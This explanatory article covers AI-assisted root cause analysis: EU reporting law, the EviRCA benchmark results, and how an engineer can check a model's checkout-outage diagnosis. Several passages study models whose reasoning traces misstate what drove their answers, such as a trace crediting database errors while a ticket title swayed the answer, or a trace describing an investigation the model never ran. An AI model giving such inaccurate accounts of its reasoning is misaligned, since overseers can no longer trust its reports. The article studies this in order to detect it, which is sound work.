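Both percentages could be misleading. Changing the random seed alone had produced different traces in 88 of the 100 clips, even with unaltered images, so a trace or path that changed after the blurring may have changed by chance. The researchers needed to measure how often traces and paths change when the images stay the same. They also blurred the whole scene, so a change would not show that the model had relied on the object it named. A better test would cover only the pedestrian mentioned in the trace, keep the seed fixed,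 and check whether the car still plans to stop.

### How the fields compare

| | Can anyone establish the truth? | Can researchers rerun the case with altered inputs? | How long does the operator have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Yes in a simulation. In a real network, engineers can change the suspected setting and repeat the drive. | Easily, because the input is a table of measurements and settings. | Often hours or days for a slow area, but minutes in a major outage. |
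| Medicine | Exam questions have an answer key. For a patient, a later test may settle the diagnosis, or nothing may. | The text is easy to edit, but a clinician has to judge whether the new case makes sense and what should change. | From minutes in an emergency to weeks in a clinic. |
| Driving | Sensors and labels show what was there, and the planned path is on record. Several actions may be reasonable. | Recorded video is easy to alter. Once the car acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and researchers need a simulator. | A second or two, too little to read a trace. |

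Medicine has the most direct evidence about faithfulness, even though the correct answer is often harder to establish there than in telecoms. Researchers can run a hint test without being certain of the diagnosis, because they only need to record how the model's answer changes when they add the hint. Telecoms researchers have reliable labels and data that is easy to alter, but the two studies above used them mainly to improve and measure accuracy.

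Diagnosing a cloud incident is most like diagnosing a mobile network. Researchers can alter the stored telemetry, and a successful repair often confirms the cause, but the engineer may have only minutes to decide. In driving, nobody can use the trace to decide whether to brake. Only an automatic monitor or a later investigator can use it, and an investigator who finds "stop" in the trace still has to check what the car did.

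## How can a diagnosis be checked without relying on the trace?

After an outage, an organisation may have to explain the cause to a regulator as well as its engineers. Whether it needs a faithful reasoning trace depends on what it has to explain.

### What the law asks organisations to explain

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health, as well as cloud providers and online marketplaces. Under Article 23, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report, due a month after that assessment, must include the type of threat or root cause "that is likely to have triggered the incident", so a probable cause is enough.

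DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, goes further. Its text on EUR-Lex requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have procedures ensuring that root causes are "identified, documented and addressed". After a major incident, a firm submits its final report once it has finished its root cause analysis and has actual figures for the damage. The report template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) requires the firm to classify the root cause, describe the sequence of events and contributing factors, and explain how its repairs will address the cause.

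For attacks, the template also has a field for describing the investigation that identified the cause, where applicable. A firm that pastes a model's reasoning trace into this field could be describing an investigation that never took place. The log of the model's queries and their results would be a safer source.

The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. For high-risk systems, Article 13 covers transparency towards the organisations that use them, and Article 14 covers human oversight. Article 86 covers a person's right to an explanation of an individual decision. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December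 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so anyone who depends on Article 86 should check its date and wording separately in the amended Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended Act with the changes marked. A model that diagnoses faults in a shop's checkout is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that helps to run an electricity grid might.

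These laws call for two kinds of explanation. Under NIS2 and DORA, an incident report has to explain why the system failed. If a reporting job really did use up the payment database's connections, an incident report that says so is accurate even if the model guessed. A loan applicant who was rated poorly by a model wants to know why the model gave that rating. Only this second kind of explanation needs a faithful trace, or some other reliable evidence of what influenced the model.

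The shop's engineer might also ask the second question, for example after a wrong diagnosis or before letting the model make repairs on its own. But during the outage she mainly needs to answer the first, which she can do from the system's own records.

### Letting code collect the evidence

A diagnosis relies less on the model's account if ordinary software gathers the evidence. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system in which fixed code finds the anomalies and the model only chooses between possible causes.

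The code first works out the normal range of every measurement over the whole day, then looks for large, lasting departures from it during the incident. It uses different rules for different kinds of measurement. For example, a measurement that usually stays near zero must also exceed a fixed minimum, so that a tiny rise doesn't count as a fault. The code also flags failed or slow calls in the request traces and unusual bursts of messages in the logs.

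Each anomaly becomes an "evidence card" listing the component, the type of resource, the start time, the supporting measurements and some possible reasons. If several services on one machine slow down together, the code adds a card for the machine, which may be at fault even if its own measurements look normal. If nothing passes the thresholds, the code supplies the closest candidates and marks them as weak leads.

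The model receives the cards and a few read-only tools. It can look at a graph of one measurement, the map of calls between services or a sample of log lines, but it cannot run its own code. After the model chooses a cause, the system takes the fault's start time from the matching card, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

In one incident from a telecoms company, the code produced six cards for a half-hour period. Two databases had brief spikes in connections between 04:01 and 04:03, but the service as a whole did not deteriorate until 04:19, so the model ruled them out. One container (an isolated package of running software) had high processor use from 04:19, and calls to it took 3.9 times as long as usual. Another container on the same machine was healthy, so a fault in the machine was unlikely. The model correctly identified the container's processor as the cause.

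Wang and colleagues tested the system on all 335 OpenRCA failures and compared it with RCA-Agent, the agent that Microsoft released with that test. RCA-Agent writes and runs its own code on the raw telemetry. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model in both systems:

| Company's systems | EviRCA: fully correct | RCA-Agent: fully correct | EviRCA: cost per case | RCA-Agent: cost per case |
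|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 52.2% | 17.6% | 102,000 tokens, 182 seconds | 1.53 million tokens, 577 seconds |
| Telecom | 62.7% | 11.8% | 48,000 tokens, 32 seconds | 1.24 million tokens, 622 seconds |
| Market | 29.7% | 9.5% | 66,000 tokens, 41 seconds | 1.54 million tokens, 685 seconds |

Overall, EviRCA got 43.9% of cases fully correct with this model and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. RCA-Agent got about 13% with each.

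RCA-Agent is now a weak baseline. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, gave OpenRCA cases to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, without special preparation. Codex got about 45% right with GPT-5.5. They used only the last fifth of the cases and gave each company equal weight, so this result is not directly comparable with EviRCA's, but EviRCA has no clear lead over a strong general agent. Codex got only 20% right with a DeepSeek-V4 model, which suggests that preparing the evidence may help weaker models more.

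EviRCA's failures show how much still depends on the model's judgement. In 22.5% of its wrong diagnoses of single faults, the evidence didn't include the true component. In 35%, the evidence included it, but the model chose another component that the fault had only affected, because that component's anomaly was stronger. The model gave the wrong reason in a further 21% and the wrong propagation path in 14%.

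The fixed code can miss things too. In 89.6% of the network faults that the system failed to diagnose at the Market company, the evidence did not include the true component. The model also has to choose from a fixed list of components and reasons. At the shop, it could not name the reporting job as the cause unless someone had put the job on the list.

The cards make a diagnosis easier to check because the same telemetry always produces the same cards, and the engineer can inspect them without reading anything the model wrote. But a ticket title that names the database could still influence which card the model picks, and the model might not mention the title in its explanation. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, not whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones.

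### A field called "reasoning trace"

Other systems simply require the model to write down its reasoning. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires three fields in the output: the faulty component, an explanation and a "reasoning trace". According to the paper, the trace records the inference process and makes the result easier to interpret and trace back. The system named the right component in 48.25% of 400 injected failures, but the researchers did not test whether the traces were faithful.

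The trace in the paper's published example lists four actions: analysing request traces, checking metrics, searching logs and checking the error rate. But according to the paper, software extracts the anomalies from all three kinds of telemetry before the model receives anything. The trace therefore reads like a record of the model's own investigation, although the model seems to have been summarising results it was given.

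The explanation in this example also treats a symptom as the cause. The model correctly names the shopping-cart service but blames a response timeout, with response times of about 97 seconds, when all the running copies of that service had crashed. A score for evidence coverage would still give the trace credit for mentioning response times and errors, since both are on the list of expected evidence.

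The field has some value, because an engineer can look up a figure like 97,246 milliseconds. But looking it up only checks a statement about the shopping-cart service. Because the field is compulsory, the model will write something in it whatever led to the diagnosis.

### Five checks on the checkout diagnosis

Suppose the model has blamed the payment database for the slow checkout, citing the connection errors that began at 14:03. The ticket's title was "Payment DB down again?". The engineer can make five checks, three on the diagnosis and two on the trace. The costs are rough estimates:

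| Check | What it tests | Cost during the outage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cited records | The diagnosis | A minute or two, or seconds with a script | Evidence that the model left out |
| Check the time order and dependencies | The diagnosis | Five to ten minutes | Causes that nobody recorded |
| Rerun without the cited evidence | The trace | Minutes to hours of computing | Other records containing the same information |
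| Rerun without the suggestive title | The trace | The same | Hints elsewhere, such as in old chat messages |
| Try a reversible repair | The diagnosis | Minutes, plus the risk of making things worse | A recovery that has another cause |

DiagGuard prompts an agent to make some checks of this kind on its own answer. Here a person or a simple script makes them, so they don't depend on a model that may have misread the evidence the first time. The engineer should start from a list of the cited records without the model's reasoning, since reading that reasoning can make people slightly more likely to agree with the model.

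### Do the records exist, and does the order fit?

She first searches the payment database's log for the errors, checking that she has the right service, date and time zone. The errors are there, and the log for the same hour the day before has none, so the evidence is real and unusual. This check would have caught an invented error, but it can't reveal what the model failed to look at.

Next she checks whether the order of events fits. The errors began at 14:03 and the checkout's response time rose at 14:05, which seems right. But if the shop records response times only every five minutes, a slowdown that began at 14:01 would first appear at 14:05, so the two-minute gap wouldn't show which came first. She therefore uses request traces, which record the time of each call, and finds that the first slow request came at 14:04.

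She then follows one slow request. The payment service waited eight seconds for the database, so the link in the diagnosis exists. But the database's records show only 10 milliseconds of work on that request. The payment service had spent nearly all of the eight seconds waiting for a free connection. A list of open connections shows that a reporting job, started at 14:00, holds almost all of them.

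The model stopped one step short of the root cause. Everything it cited was true, so someone who checked only its citations would have accepted the diagnosis. The engineer found the job because she compared the two ends of the call and asked what was using the connections. If the database had not kept a list of connections, she might have stopped at the same point as the model.

### Was the cited evidence decisive?

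The reruns can help explain why the model stopped there, but they don't help restore the checkout, so they can normally wait until it is working again. The engineer needs a saved copy of the telemetry as it was when the model made its diagnosis, because a different answer on live data may only reflect what has happened since. Each run should start a new conversation, with no memory of the first diagnosis and no permission to change anything.

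For one set of runs, she replaces the database's log with the log from a healthy day. For another, she restores the real log and changes the ticket's title to "Checkout slow". She also repeats the original case, because the model's answers vary by chance. These results are invented:

| Version of the case | Runs that blame the database |
|---|---|
| Original log and title | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy log, original title | 8 of 10 |
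| Original log, neutral title | 3 of 10 |

Removing the errors made almost no difference, but changing the title made a large one. If the title had no effect, a gap as large as the one between nine and three would occur only about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. With the formula used earlier for hints, the title accounts for at least

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.3}{0.9} \approx 67\%$$

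of the database diagnoses made under it, although ten runs per version make this a rough estimate. If the original trace presents the errors as decisive and never mentions the title, it is probably a poor account of what led to the diagnosis.

The result for the log is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on the long waits that the request traces still show. The engineer could remove those too, but a case with no sign of database trouble is a different incident, and the model should give a different answer. The mismatch between a healthy log and eight-second waits may also affect the diagnosis by itself.

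A neutral title removes only one possible influence. If the model's tools also return an old chat message blaming the database, both sets of runs will contain it, so the comparison will not reveal its effect.

If each run used as many tokens and took as long as in the Bank cases, EviRCA would need about 3 million tokens for these 30 runs. They would take 90 minutes one after another, or about three minutes if they all ran at once. RCA-Agent would need about 46 million tokens and nearly five hours one after another, or about ten minutes in parallel. It is unclear how often reruns on real incidents would give a result as clear as this one.

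### Testing the cause with a repair

The engineer now suspects the reporting job, and she can test that by pausing it. If the connections free up and the checkout recovers within a minute, the job was probably the cause, though it might have been about to finish anyway. If she resumes the job and the checkout slows again, coincidence becomes much less likely, but she may prefer to do that at night or on a test system.

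The model's diagnosis suggests restarting the payment database, but pausing the reporting job is a better test. A restart would cut off the job along with every other connection, so the checkout would probably recover and appear to confirm the wrong diagnosis. The slowdown would then return the next time someone ran the report. Pausing the job leaves the database running, so the checkout should recover only if the job was the problem. A pause is also easy to undo, whereas a restart interrupts other work and may erase the list of connections that identified the job.

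Huang and colleagues describe a real incident at a large cloud company in which a failed repair exposed a wrong diagnosis. A human engineer saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 while the database rejected new connections, and blamed a database fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not solved the problem. Another container's processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and after engineers restarted that container, all services recovered. The drop in sessions was real but had not caused the failure, so looking up the cited records would not have exposed the mistake.

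That restart showed that the fault was in the container, but not why its processor use had surged, because a restart clears many different problems. Six days later, the first engineer handled a similar alert on another service, checked the containers' processor use first and quickly found the faulty one.
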